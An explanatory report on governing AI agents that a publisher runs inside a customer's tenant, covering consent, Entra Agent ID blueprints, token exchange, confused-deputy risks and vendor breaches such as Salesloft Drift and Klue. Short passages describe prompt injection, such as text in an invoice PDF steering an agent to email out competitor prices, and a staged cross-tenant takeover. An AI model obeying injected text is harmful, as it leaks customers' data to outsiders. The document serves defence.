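# Governing AI agents that act across a publisher's and a customer's environments

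## What does it mean for an AI agent to work across a publisher's and a customer's environment?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results in a loop. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An agent replying to a supplier can look up the order, send the reply and change the record of what the company owes, whereas a chatbot can draft the reply and leave a person to send it.

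When a business buys an AI agent instead of building one, the publisher is the company that builds and sells the agent and usually keeps running part of it. The customer is the organisation that uses the agent on its own data and systems. The agent's software may run on computers that the publisher controls while it reads the customer's email and writes to the customer's accounts. Neither company controls or sees the whole system. Governing such an agent means deciding what it may do, stopping it when it exceeds those limits, and keeping records that show what happened.

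Agents are already common in business. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for tracking and controlling them. That figure includes agents that companies built for their own use, so it does not measure how many work across two companies.

### Tenants, platforms and models

Most companies rent their email, file storage and accounting software from a platform operator such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Salesforce. The operator serves thousands of organisations from the same data centres and gives each one a tenant, a separate area with its own users, data and administrators. Each organisation decides who can access its tenant. Microsoft says a tenant in Entra ID, its system for managing accounts and access, generally represents one organisation or security boundary. The tenant holds that organisation's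 users, groups, devices and applications.

The publisher often has a tenant on the same platform. Its administrators have no power in the customer's tenant unless the customer grants it.

Other companies use the word "tenant" differently, which makes their advice confusing to compare. In Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance, a tenant is typically one of the customers that share a provider's service. Google Cloud publishes a design for "multi-tenant" agents in which the tenants are business units of a single organisation, such as a retailer's electronics and home goods divisions. Google's design has a central team that can set rules for every tenant, which a publisher and its customer don't have.

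Publishers usually rely on another company's model. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A publisher that builds on one of these may not run the model itself, but instead send text to the model provider and get text back.

Definitions of "agent" vary, and the term is applied loosely to products. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, could change things on a computer as well as read them, and could work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries similarly describe an agent as a model combined with tools, outside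 data, memory and a way of planning, meant to run without continuous human intervention.

### Where the parts run

Four parts of an agent matter for who controls what. The model produces the next step. The control software, or orchestration layer, assembles the model's input text, reads the reply and carries out the step. The tools are the connections the control software uses to read or change something, such as a mailbox search or a payment form. The data is whatever the agent reads and writes.

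*Production ready architectures for AI apps and agents on Marketplace* (code4clouds, Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes agents that the publisher hosts for many customers at once, agents that each customer hosts in its own tenant, and hybrids of the two.

| | Hosted by the publisher | Installed in the customer's tenant | Split between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The publisher runs it or calls a model provider | Runs in the customer's tenant, or the installed software calls an outside provider | Usually on the publisher's side |
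| Control software | The publisher runs one service for many customers | Runs in the customer's tenant | Mostly on the publisher's side, sometimes with a part in the customer's tenant |
| Tools | The publisher runs the connections, which reach into the customer's systems | Run in the customer's tenant | Run in the customer's tenant, on instructions from the publisher's side |
| Data | Often starts in the customer's tenant; copies go to the publisher | Stays in the customer's tenant, apart from what goes to an outside model | Stored in the customer's tenant; extracts go to the publisher |
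| Updates | The publisher, for all customers | The customer, or the publisher if it keeps access | Each company updates its own part |

A publisher can keep access to an agent installed in the customer's tenant. *AI apps and agents* (Brady-B, 2026), a guide to selling through Microsoft's online shop for business software, describes several kinds of installation. With a container or a virtual machine, the publisher supplies packaged software and the customer runs it. With a managed application, the software sits in the customer's part of the cloud, but the publisher keeps permission to operate and update it. The publisher's staff and update systems, rather than the agent, then reach into the customer's environment from outside.

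Amazon's guidance instead distinguishes agents by whether customers share them. AWS's *Agents meet multi-tenancy* contrasts a separate copy of the agent for each customer with a single agent in the provider's environment that serves them all, and AWS's *Agent deployment models* adds mixtures, in which customers share some of a provider's agents but not others. A separate copy keeps one customer's work away from another's, but if the publisher runs that copy in its own environment, the customer's data still has to leave the customer's tenant.

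Code4clouds lists several common design mistakes, including the assumption that data lives inside the same boundary as the software that uses it. A single routine task is enough to show how often this assumption fails.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a publisher sells an invoice agent. It reads a customer's accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order (the customer's record of what it agreed to buy) and prepares the payment. The publisher hosts the control software and calls a model from a separate provider. The mailbox, the purchase orders and the accounting system are in the customer's tenant. A furniture supplier now bills the customer £3,600 for 40 chairs.

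1. The supplier emails the invoice as a PDF to the accounts mailbox. An outsider's text is now inside the customer's tenant.
2. The customer's mail service notifies the publisher's control software that a message has arrived. Crossing: customer to publisher.
3. The control software asks for the message and presents a token, a digital credential that stands in for a password. The mail service checks the token and returns the email and the PDF. Crossing: into the customer's tenant and back. The publisher now holds a copy of the invoice, with the supplier's bank details.
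4. The control software adds the invoice to the publisher's standing instructions and sends everything to the model. The model's reply calls for the matching purchase order. Crossing: publisher to model provider and back.
5. The control software fetches the purchase order, which shows 40 chairs at £85 each, or £3,400. Crossing: into the customer's tenant and back.
6. The control software sends the order to the model. Since the two totals differ by £200, the model's next reply calls for a search of the mailbox for earlier messages about the price. The search turns up an email announcing a rise to £90 and a buyer's acceptance. Crossing: to the model provider and back, then into the customer's tenant and back.
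7. The control software sends those messages to the model, which returns a payment of £3,600, and writes the draft into the accounting system. Crossing: to the model provider and back, then into the customer's tenant. This is the first step that changes the customer's records.
8. A clerk in the customer's finance team checks the draft and releases the money. The agent has to wait for that permission, which makes this step an approval gate. It takes place wholly inside the customer's tenant.

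For one invoice, the publisher's software accessed the customer's tenant four times and changed something there once. Moving the control software into the customer's tenant would make most of that access internal, but each call to an outside model would still send the invoice text out of the tenant.

The Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software for smaller firms, does part of this job. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, it watches a mailbox, extracts the contents of PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a person to review. Unlike the invoice agent here, it doesn't match purchase orders. Microsoft is also both publisher and platform operator, which removes one of the company boundaries. Even so, Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* warns that an administrator must allow data to move to another region if the Azure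 OpenAI service isn't available in the customer's own.

### Microsoft's statement of the problem

The most explicit description of what this arrangement demands is Julio Colon's *Governing AI apps and agents for Marketplace* (2026), a 9 April post on Microsoft's blog for companies that sell through its marketplace. Colon writes that governance must operate continuously "in both the publisher's and the customer's tenants", even after the agent has been certified or put into use. Colon also calls for stricter limits when an agent acts across tenants, reads sensitive data or holds elevated permissions, which allow high-impact acts such as paying money or deleting records.

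The invoice agent works across tenants and reads the bank details on every invoice. If its account can release payments as well as draft them, it also has elevated permissions. The strict setting is the normal one for an agent like this, and Colon gives no scale for how strict that setting should be.

Colon divides governance into policy, enforcement and evidence. Policy sets out what the agent may do and which data it may use. For example, the invoice agent may read the accounts mailbox and draft payments, but may not open the personnel files. Enforcement applies those rules while the agent is running. Colon sorts the agent's actions into those that need a person's approval, those that may go ahead automatically within set limits, and those that the system always blocks. Evidence is the record that lets someone check later who started an action, what data the agent used and why the action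 went ahead. Colon separates enforcement from monitoring because monitoring explains an event only after it has happened. A log entry can help explain how the agent paid a fraudster, but it can't prevent the payment.

The scheme is fairly ordinary inside one company, but when an agent works across two, the parts of the scheme can be split between them. For example, the customer may write a rule that any payment above £5,000 needs a second approver, but the publisher's control software may be the only thing that checks the rule, and the record of the check may be in a log that the customer can't open. Colon assigns building the controls to the publisher, and configuring and operating them to the customer. This division leaves a good deal to settle when something goes wrong.

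All this is a vendor's advice to companies that want to sell through its shop. Colon reports no tests, so the post doesn't show whether publishers that follow the advice have fewer incidents. AWS's *Focus area 3*, Amazon's equivalent, asks for clear policy, data and identity boundaries around every agent that serves several customers and warns that governance otherwise becomes a patchwork, but it doesn't include measurements either. Microsoft says it tested the Payables Agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios and on malicious invoices, but its FAQ gives no scores.

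The problem is better supported than the remedy. Staufer and colleagues, who don't sell a platform, concluded that a business agent is a joint product of the platform that supplies it and the business that deploys it, and that "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the agents. The six government agencies are more cautious than Microsoft about the remedy. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas Colon would allow sensitive work under tighter limits. Under the agencies' advice, a customer probably shouldn't have bought the invoice agent yet.

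### What an agent adds to vendor access

Companies gave outside vendors access to their systems long before AI agents existed. A conventional invoice program copied the supplier's name, the date and the total into a table, and did the same with every invoice until a programmer changed it. The customer had to trust the publisher's security and honesty, but it could find out in advance what the program would do.

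An agent's steps depend on what it finds. Nobody at the publisher wrote a rule telling the invoice agent to search for an email about chair prices. Microsoft says the Payables Agent's steps "aren't hardcoded" and that AI decides them from the context, which lets it cope with custom fields and error messages that its designers never saw. That flexibility also makes the agent harder to predict. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently even when the prompts (the text that goes to the model) look identical. A customer reviewing an agent before purchase can therefore learn what its permissions allow, but can't get a complete list of what the agent will do with them.

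The agent also reads text that outsiders wrote, and that text can change its behaviour. A conventional program treats the words on an invoice as data to copy, but a language model receives them in the same stream of text as the publisher's instructions and may treat a sentence in the invoice as an instruction too. Planting text to exploit this is called prompt injection. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the invoice agent's case, anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send it text, and the agent already has access to the customer's purchase orders and payment drafts. Julio Colon (2026), in *Securing AI apps and agents on Microsoft Marketplace*, therefore calls for checking each access to data afresh rather than trusting a connection because it was safe before.

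Finally, the agent can change after the customer has approved it. The publisher may rewrite the instructions, or the model provider may alter the model. In *Designing a reliable environment strategy for Microsoft Marketplace AI apps and agents* (2026), Colon warns that model versions shift, "sometimes silently", and that a publisher's change affects every tenant where the product runs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and supporting systems while the address that other software calls stays the same. As a result, the publisher may ship a different agent without changing its own code.

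Researchers have measured such shifts in models, though not in agents working in customers' tenants. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. Some variation is noise, since the same version gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The paper also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

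Colon recommends that publishers fix the model version they use and test any new version before release. It also recommends that customers who install the agent themselves should decide when to update it. When the publisher hosts the agent, the customer has no separate copy whose update it can delay. Unless the publisher offers a choice of versions, a change made by the publisher or its model provider affects how the agent behaves in the customer's accounts that same day.

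## How does a publisher's agent get authority inside a customer's tenant?

Before the invoice agent could open the accounts mailbox, someone at the customer had to grant access, and the platform had to issue a token based on that grant. The customer makes such grants a few times, and the publisher's software then obtains tokens throughout the day without further approval.

Most business platforms grant this authority through OAuth, an open standard that lets outside software use a service without receiving anyone's password. A person approves a list of permissions, and the platform issues tokens limited to those permissions.

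### From purchase to operation

Microsoft's advice to publishers puts the whole relationship in order. Julio Colon (2026), in *Design tenant linking to scale selling on Microsoft Marketplace*, lists six stages, shown here with the invoice agent:

1. **Buy.** The customer purchases the agent.
2. **Activate.** The publisher links the purchase to the customer's tenant, so that its software knows which tenant it is serving.
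3. **Consent.** The customer approves a few permissions, enough to sign in an administrator and set the agent up.
4. **Provision.** The publisher and the customer create what the agent needs, such as its account and its settings.
5. **Operate.** The agent starts work. The publisher may now ask for more, such as permission to read the accounts mailbox and later to write payment drafts.
6. **Revoke.** The customer withdraws the permissions and ends the link.

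Colon distinguishes between linking, which identifies the tenant the publisher is dealing with, and consent, which determines what the agent may do there. The publisher does most of the linking itself, since Microsoft Entra doesn't require a formal relationship between the two tenants. For *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part series from the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, researchers needed only an administrator's consent to connect an agent across two tenants.

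Colon also separates consent at activation from consent for operation. At activation, the administrator hasn't seen the agent do anything, and Microsoft's marketplace rules allow only limited consent. Requests for wider access should come when the customer turns on the feature that needs it. Every later request can stall while waiting for an administrator's approval, so a publisher has a reason to ask for everything at activation. Colon names excessive requests among the most common causes of delayed or failed certification, but gives no figures.

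### Who consents, and on whose behalf the agent acts

An employee can sometimes approve an agent for their own use, which is called user consent. Administrator consent is an administrator's approval of the agent for the organisation. Whether the agent acts on behalf of a person or as itself is a separate choice.

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent why a furniture bill is £200 higher than the order. With a delegated permission, the agent searches the mailbox on the clerk's behalf. It can open only what both the permission and the clerk's own access allow, so it can't read the payroll folder if the clerk can't. The token identifies the clerk as the user and the agent as the one acting.

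An agent can use an application permission to process an invoice that arrives when nobody is signed in. It then acts as itself, so no user's access limits what it can reach. In Microsoft 365, the application permission to read mail covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator narrows it. A customer with 300 mailboxes could easily give the agent access to all of them when it only needs to watch one.

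Only an administrator can approve application permissions. Employees can approve some delegated permissions if the customer's policy lets them. According to Colon, user consent suits products that only read data or that respond to a user's request, but most AI products in Microsoft's marketplace need administrator consent because they work in the background or across many users' data. The invoice agent needs administrator consent for the same reason.

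The security firm Compass Security recommends delegated permissions over application permissions where possible. Delegated permissions are harder to use for background work, which continues after the user has left. The publisher can use a refresh token to obtain new access tokens during that time. The agent then stays within the user's access, but it also keeps acting in the user's name long after the conversation in which the user agreed to it.

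### The accounts behind an agent in Microsoft Entra

In Entra, the publisher of an ordinary outside application registers it once, in the publisher's own tenant. Each customer's tenant then gets a service principal, a local account that represents the application there. Compass Security (2026) notes that the customer cannot directly control how safely the publisher runs such an account.

Microsoft built Entra Agent ID, generally available since 1 May 2026, on top of that design. It splits the local account into several parts.

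| Object | Where it exists | What it does for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint | The publisher's tenant | Serves as the template, holds the credential and lists the permissions the agent needs |
| Blueprint principal | Each customer's tenant, one per blueprint | Represents the blueprint locally and can create agent identities |
| Agent identity | The customer's tenant, often several per blueprint | Is the account the agent acts as; it has permissions but no credential |
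| Agent user (optional) | The customer's tenant, at most one per agent identity | Is a user account for systems that accept only users, such as a mailbox or a Teams channel |

The blueprint is in a company's own tenant when the company builds an agent for itself. A publisher that sells an agent sets its blueprint to work in many tenants, and each customer adds the blueprint to its own tenant.

With separate agent identities, the customer could use one for British invoices and another for German ones, give them different permissions, and disable either without stopping the other. Microsoft also lets administrators apply a rule to every agent made from the same blueprint, or disable them all at once.

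Adding a publisher's blueprint takes two consents, as Compass Security found when it tested the process in 2026. One creates the blueprint principal in the customer's tenant, and the other grants the blueprint's requested permissions.

Agent identities can then inherit permissions from the blueprint principal. Microsoft requires the publisher to have marked the relevant service as inheritable on the blueprint, and the customer's administrator to have granted the permission to the blueprint principal. Every present and future agent identity made from that blueprint in the customer's tenant then receives the permission. An administrator who approves mail access with the British agent in mind therefore also approves it for the German agent and for any agent later created from the blueprint.

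Inheritance saves administrators from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but it also makes an agent's access harder to see. Inherited permissions appear only in the token while the agent is running, not on the agent identity in Microsoft's admin centre or programming interface. An administrator who checks the agent's own permissions might find none listed, even though the agent can read every mailbox. Seeing its full access also requires checking the blueprint's settings and the blueprint principal's grants. Microsoft's guidance describes an agent for sensitive administrative tasks whose developer deliberately excludes its strongest permissions from inheritance, so that each installation needs a separate decision.

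Until recently, the publisher could also add agent identities without the customer's approval. Microsoft gave every blueprint principal the right to create them, and its documentation said customers couldn't revoke that right. The security company Semperis tried to revoke it during the preview and failed. Through inheritance, a publisher could create an agent in the customer's tenant that had mail access from the start. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* (Nair, 2026), Microsoft scheduled a change for 4 November 2026. From then on, an administrator must grant the right explicitly, and agents that relied on the automatic grant may get errors.

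The same rollout let ordinary users create blueprints in their own organisation's tenant unless an administrator turns the setting off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). Previously, only administrators and people with a special developer role could create them. An employee can also bring in an outside publisher's blueprint by accepting the consent page when first signing in to the agent, if the customer's consent policy permits it. A customer that wants administrators to decide which agents enter its tenant has to check both the blueprint creation setting and the consent policy.

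### How a credential becomes a token

An agent identity has no password or certificate, so the publisher's software has to go through the blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes two exchanges for an agent that acts as itself:

1. The publisher's software contacts Entra at the customer's tenant. It presents the blueprint's credential and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an exchange token, whose only use is to obtain another token.
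2. The software sends the exchange token back, this time as the agent identity, and names the service it wants to reach. Entra checks that the exchange token came from that identity's own blueprint. It then returns an access token carrying the identity's permissions, both direct and inherited.

The mail service accepts this access token in step 3 of the invoice example. When the agent works for the clerk, the software adds the clerk's token to the second exchange. An agent user needs one more exchange because the blueprint must first act as the agent identity, which then acts as the agent user. Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol* allows only one agent identity to act as a given agent user.

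Each agent identity belongs to exactly one blueprint, so one blueprint cannot use another's agents. The design also keeps credentials out of the customer's tenant, where an intruder who controlled an agent identity might otherwise add one. Compass Security tried to attach credentials directly to an agent identity and to a blueprint principal, and Entra rejected both attempts.

Access tokens don't last long. In Compass's tests, a token for an agent identity lasted about ten minutes. Datadog Security Labs received a one-hour token for a blueprint principal. When a token expires, the software repeats the exchanges to get a new one, without human involvement. A grant therefore keeps producing working tokens until someone withdraws it. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen access token but do little about a stolen credential, because the thief can keep requesting new tokens.

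How the publisher protects the credential therefore matters a lot. The credential can be a certificate or a secret, which is a long string much like a password. It can also be a managed identity, where Microsoft's cloud confirms the identity of the publisher's software, so the publisher has no secret to store. Microsoft prefers managed identities and warns against using secrets for agents in live use.

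### One credential behind every customer

Microsoft says that an agent identity in Entra Agent ID can get tokens only in the tenant where it was created and can't reach resources in other tenants. This seems to contradict Datadog Security Labs, which says that a credential added to a blueprint in the publisher's tenant can authenticate the agent identities in every customer's tenant.

Both statements are true, because Microsoft's restriction applies to tokens and Datadog's warning is about the credential used to get them. A token for customer A's invoice agent doesn't work in customer B's tenant. But the publisher's software got that token by sending the blueprint's credential to customer A's tenant, and the software, or anyone who steals the credential, can send it to customer B's tenant and get a token there.

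In a staged demonstration, Datadog Security Labs used control of a blueprint in one tenant to gain full administrative control of another, where an agent had permission to reset how users sign in. Intruders have stolen vendors' access in real incidents.

An ordinary application has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Take a publisher with 40 customers. An ordinary application has one service principal in each tenant, so its credential controls 40 accounts. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant:

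40 customers × 250 agent identities = 10,000 agent identities

Neither number is a forecast. The total could exceed 10,000, because Microsoft's limit of 250 applies to agent identities that outside platforms create with application permissions, but not to those created on behalf of a signed-in user. Most customers of an invoice agent would probably have far fewer than 250. If each had three, the publisher's credential would control 120.

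The number of accounts also isn't a good measure of harm. If a publisher divides one application's permissions among three agent identities, someone who steals the blueprint's credential gets the same access as before. Harm grows when a customer keeps adding agents for new tasks, each with permissions the others lack, behind that one credential. Separate identities protect the customer when one agent goes wrong on its own, but not when someone has the blueprint's credential.

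The customer can do little to check how well the publisher guards the blueprint's credentials. According to Datadog Security Labs, an outside blueprint's credentials don't appear in the customer's tenant. Sign-in logs can show that the publisher's software used a secret, but not that an intruder has added one and hasn't used it yet.

Datadog suggests that customers create their own copy of the blueprint in their own tenant where they can, which puts the credential under their control. This fits an agent that the customer runs itself. When the publisher hosts the agent, its software still has to authenticate, so the customer would have to issue it a credential or trust the publisher's managed identity. With separate copies, one stolen credential no longer works for 40 customers, but an intruder may well steal all 40 credentials if the publisher keeps them in the same place.

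### The confused deputy

A publisher can also misuse its access without any theft. Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. It let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote over the records.

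The compiler in that story had authority from both the system and the user, and it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request. No one stole a password or broke into the system.

A publisher that serves 40 customers is in the same position, because its software can obtain tokens for all 40 tenants. If an employee of one customer got the software to look up an invoice in another customer's tenant, Entra would receive a valid credential and a proper request. The publisher's code has to prevent this. It should take the tenant from its record of who is signed in, never from the text of the request. The publisher creates that record in Colon's linking stage.

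To let a publisher into its AWS account, a customer creates a role, which is a set of permissions that someone else can take on, and allows the publisher's account to use it. Role names aren't secret, so a dishonest customer of the same publisher could enter another company's role name in its own settings. The publisher's software would then use that company's role and show the dishonest customer the results. AWS has a specific remedy for this problem.

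The external ID stops a dishonest customer from using the publisher's software to access another customer's role. The publisher assigns each customer a unique identifier, and the customer adds it to the conditions on its role. Whenever the publisher's software asks to use a role, it sends the identifier of the customer whose request it is handling. If a dishonest customer enters someone else's role name, the software sends the dishonest customer's identifier, which doesn't match the one on the role, so AWS denies the request.

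The remedy works only if the publisher chooses the identifiers, because a customer that could choose its own could copy another's. The software must also attach the identifier itself instead of accepting one from the user. AWS doesn't treat the identifier as secret. The identifier doesn't protect customers if an intruder takes over the publisher's systems, because the intruder can then send the right one for each customer.

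Checking identifiers doesn't help against prompt injection either. A supplier has no right to read the customer's purchase orders, but the invoice agent does. If text in the supplier's PDF gets the agent to email the supplier a competitor's prices, the supplier has used the agent's authority just as Hardy's user used the compiler's. Every identifier still matches because the agent is working in the right tenant for the right customer.

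### Newer standards for access between companies

Entra Agent ID and AWS roles each work within one platform, but the invoice agent might also need to reach an accounting service that neither Microsoft nor Amazon runs. Under ordinary OAuth, the clerk approves the connection to each such service on a separate consent screen. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* describes how this causes trouble in large companies, where administrators lose track of which agents reach which systems, and employees who see too many consent screens start approving them blindly.

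An identity assertion grant moves the decision to the customer's identity provider, the system through which its staff sign in to everything else. Okta, which sells such a system, calls the approach Cross App Access. It takes three steps:

1. The clerk signs in to the invoice agent through the customer's identity provider.
2. The agent's software asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the accounting service. The identity provider issues it only if the customer's policy allows this agent to use that service for this clerk.
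3. The agent's software sends the statement to the accounting service, which checks the signature and issues its own access token.

The clerk sees no extra consent screen, and the customer's administrators can set the rule for everyone in one place. The accounting service still controls what the clerk may see. This works only if the accounting service trusts the customer's identity provider, which it already does if staff sign in to the service through that provider.

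The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the draft in 2025. Agents have used it mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides those tools. When an agent connects without a token, the server directs it to a system that can issue one. The agent then requests a token valid only for that server, so that a careless or dishonest server can't reuse it elsewhere.

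MCP's authorization rules were still changing in 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements in the July version, covering how the parties find each other, how they check tokens and how access works in long-running tasks. The identity assertion grant is in a separate extension. Carleton (2026) announced in June, in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, that this extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

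Existing identity systems don't always fit these rules. Microsoft's engineering reference *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (May 2026) lists several conflicts between Entra and the November 2025 version of MCP. That version required software to name the server it wanted a token for, but Entra ignored the name and relied on the requested permissions. Entra's published settings also lacked a field that MCP software must find before it continues. Developers had to put an adapter between the two.

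The identity assertion grant requires a signed-in person, so it doesn't cover an agent that processes an invoice at two in the morning with no one signed in. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026) proposes a counterpart for agents that act under their own identity. The platform hosting the agent would sign a statement identifying it, and the outside service would decide what access to give. An administrator would set up the service once to trust the platform, instead of registering each agent separately, and the service would then accept agents it had never seen before. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the draft, but it is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF. For unattended work across companies, publishers in late 2026 still depend on whatever each platform provides.

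## What has gone wrong when vendors held access to customers' systems?

In the most damaging public cases, attackers broke into a vendor, took the tokens or passwords it held for its customers, and used them to copy the customers' data. They didn't have to trick an AI model. Some of these vendors sold AI agents and others sold ordinary business software, but all held standing access that someone at the customer had granted.

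### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by Salesloft. Customers authorized it to connect to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients, and sometimes to email and other services. Salesloft kept the access tokens for those connections in Drift's AWS environment.

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, from March to June 2025, The Record reported. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. When Salesloft published these findings in September, it still hadn't explained how either break-in happened, CyberScoop noted.

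*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used them to go through one Salesforce customer's account after another from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attacker counted the records, exported them in bulk, and then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems, such as AWS. A password that someone had pasted into a support request could therefore open a system that Drift had never connected to.

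The attacker didn't need the chat agent, because Salesforce accepted the tokens directly. A rule in Drift's software limiting what the agent could do therefore wouldn't have stopped the export. A check would have had to run on Salesforce's side.

In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst said the company knew of more than 700 organisations that the attacker might have reached. Salesforce told CyberScoop that the attack had affected a "small number of customers". The two accounts may differ partly because Google was counting possible victims.

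Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. The next day, 12 days after the thefts began, it worked with Salesforce to revoke every active token that linked Drift to Salesforce, and Google says the attacks stopped. Larsen and colleagues don't say who first spotted the thefts. Central control had made it easy for the thefts to spread, but it also let the two companies end the access without waiting for hundreds of administrators.

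Salesloft had indicated that only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift. The tokens worked only for accounts set up to use with Drift, so the attacker couldn't read mail in the organisations' other accounts.

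Customers did not all find out in the same way. Workday (2025) learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Elastic (2025) received no notice that the theft had affected it, but it investigated because it used Drift, and it found one exposed email account. Salesforce (2025) restored Salesloft's other connections on 7 September but kept Drift disabled.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits a short list of security controls with protecting the company from the Drift theft and from a later compromise at another vendor, Gainsight. Okta had required these controls of its critical software suppliers since late 2023. The company sells identity software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its account suggests that the same theft at a vendor needn't do the same harm to every customer.

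### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. Context.ai had a consumer product, AI Office Suite, whose AI agents prepared documents and could act in a user's other applications.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant those permissions over company data in Google Workspace. Context.ai therefore held a token that gave it access to part of Vercel's systems.

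The Vercel breach started at Context.ai, where malware infected an employee's computer in about February 2026, according to *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trend Micro. In March, the attacker used the stolen logins to enter Context.ai's AWS environment and copy users' tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs and often include passwords and keys. The attacker could read the variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, and Trend Micro notes that the sensitive setting was off by default. Vercel didn't say how many customers were affected. It described them as a "limited subset" and later added a small number of accounts. Those customers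 had no relationship with Context.ai and no way to know that their keys depended on its security.

Context.ai noticed the break-in at its AWS environment in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It didn't recognise that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens until April, when Vercel gave it more information. Shutting down an environment doesn't cancel tokens that an attacker has already copied, and according to Trend Micro's timeline, the attacker was moving through Vercel's systems in March and April.

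Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. One customer reported that OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked key, which the customer said had only ever been stored in Vercel. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach by 10 April.

Early reports got the dates wrong. On 20 April, Trend Micro said the compromise began in June 2024, marked that date as confirmed, and calculated that the intrusion had lasted 22 months. A day later it corrected the start to February 2026, cut the duration to about two months, and said it had overstated how far the exposure spread. The start date matters to anyone searching for signs of an intruder, because many Google Workspace subscriptions keep the relevant logs for only six months by default. Vercel didn't close the incident until 16 October.

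### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells software that helps sales teams track their competitors. Customers had connected it to Salesforce and other services such as Slack and Google Drive, and Klue held the tokens for those connections.

According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub credential on 11 June to add code to the service that ran Klue's connections, and the code collected customers' tokens. CrowdStrike couldn't establish how the attacker had obtained the credential. Huntress, a security company whose data the attacker copied, says Klue had created the credential for a prototype that it later abandoned (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*), but the credential still worked.

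FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, reported in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that more than a dozen organisations had confirmed that the theft affected them. They included the password manager LastPass and several security companies, among them Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium and BeyondTrust. The attacker mostly took sales data, such as business contacts, price quotes and support cases. Huntress found no effect on its own products. The companies' expertise in security evidently did little to protect them from a forgotten credential at a supplier.

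Accounts differ on who noticed the breach. Klue says Salesforce warned it on 12 June about suspicious activity from Klue's service. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, credits ReliaQuest, a security company that was also a Klue customer. According to the timeline in Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), Klue itself identified unusual connections that day. An outside warning seems more likely, because Klue had little reason to credit an outsider unless one had warned it.

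Klue disabled the affected servers on the morning of Salesforce's warning. By 13 June it had revoked all its customers' tokens and sent a general alert. According to a Huntress statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), the alert didn't say which customers the theft had affected. On 16 June, the attackers began emailing Huntress staff, giving them 48 hours to respond. Salesforce announced on 17 June that it had disabled Klue's application.

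Klue cut off Salesforce access about a day after the theft began, compared with 12 days for Drift, but a day was still long enough for automated scripts to copy the data.

Klue's summary of the investigation gives no sign that its AI features were involved. A stolen credential and some added code are enough to explain the theft. The case is good evidence of what can happen when a vendor stores many customers' tokens, but it provides no evidence about how AI agents behave.

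### Failures without a theft: Asana and EchoLeak

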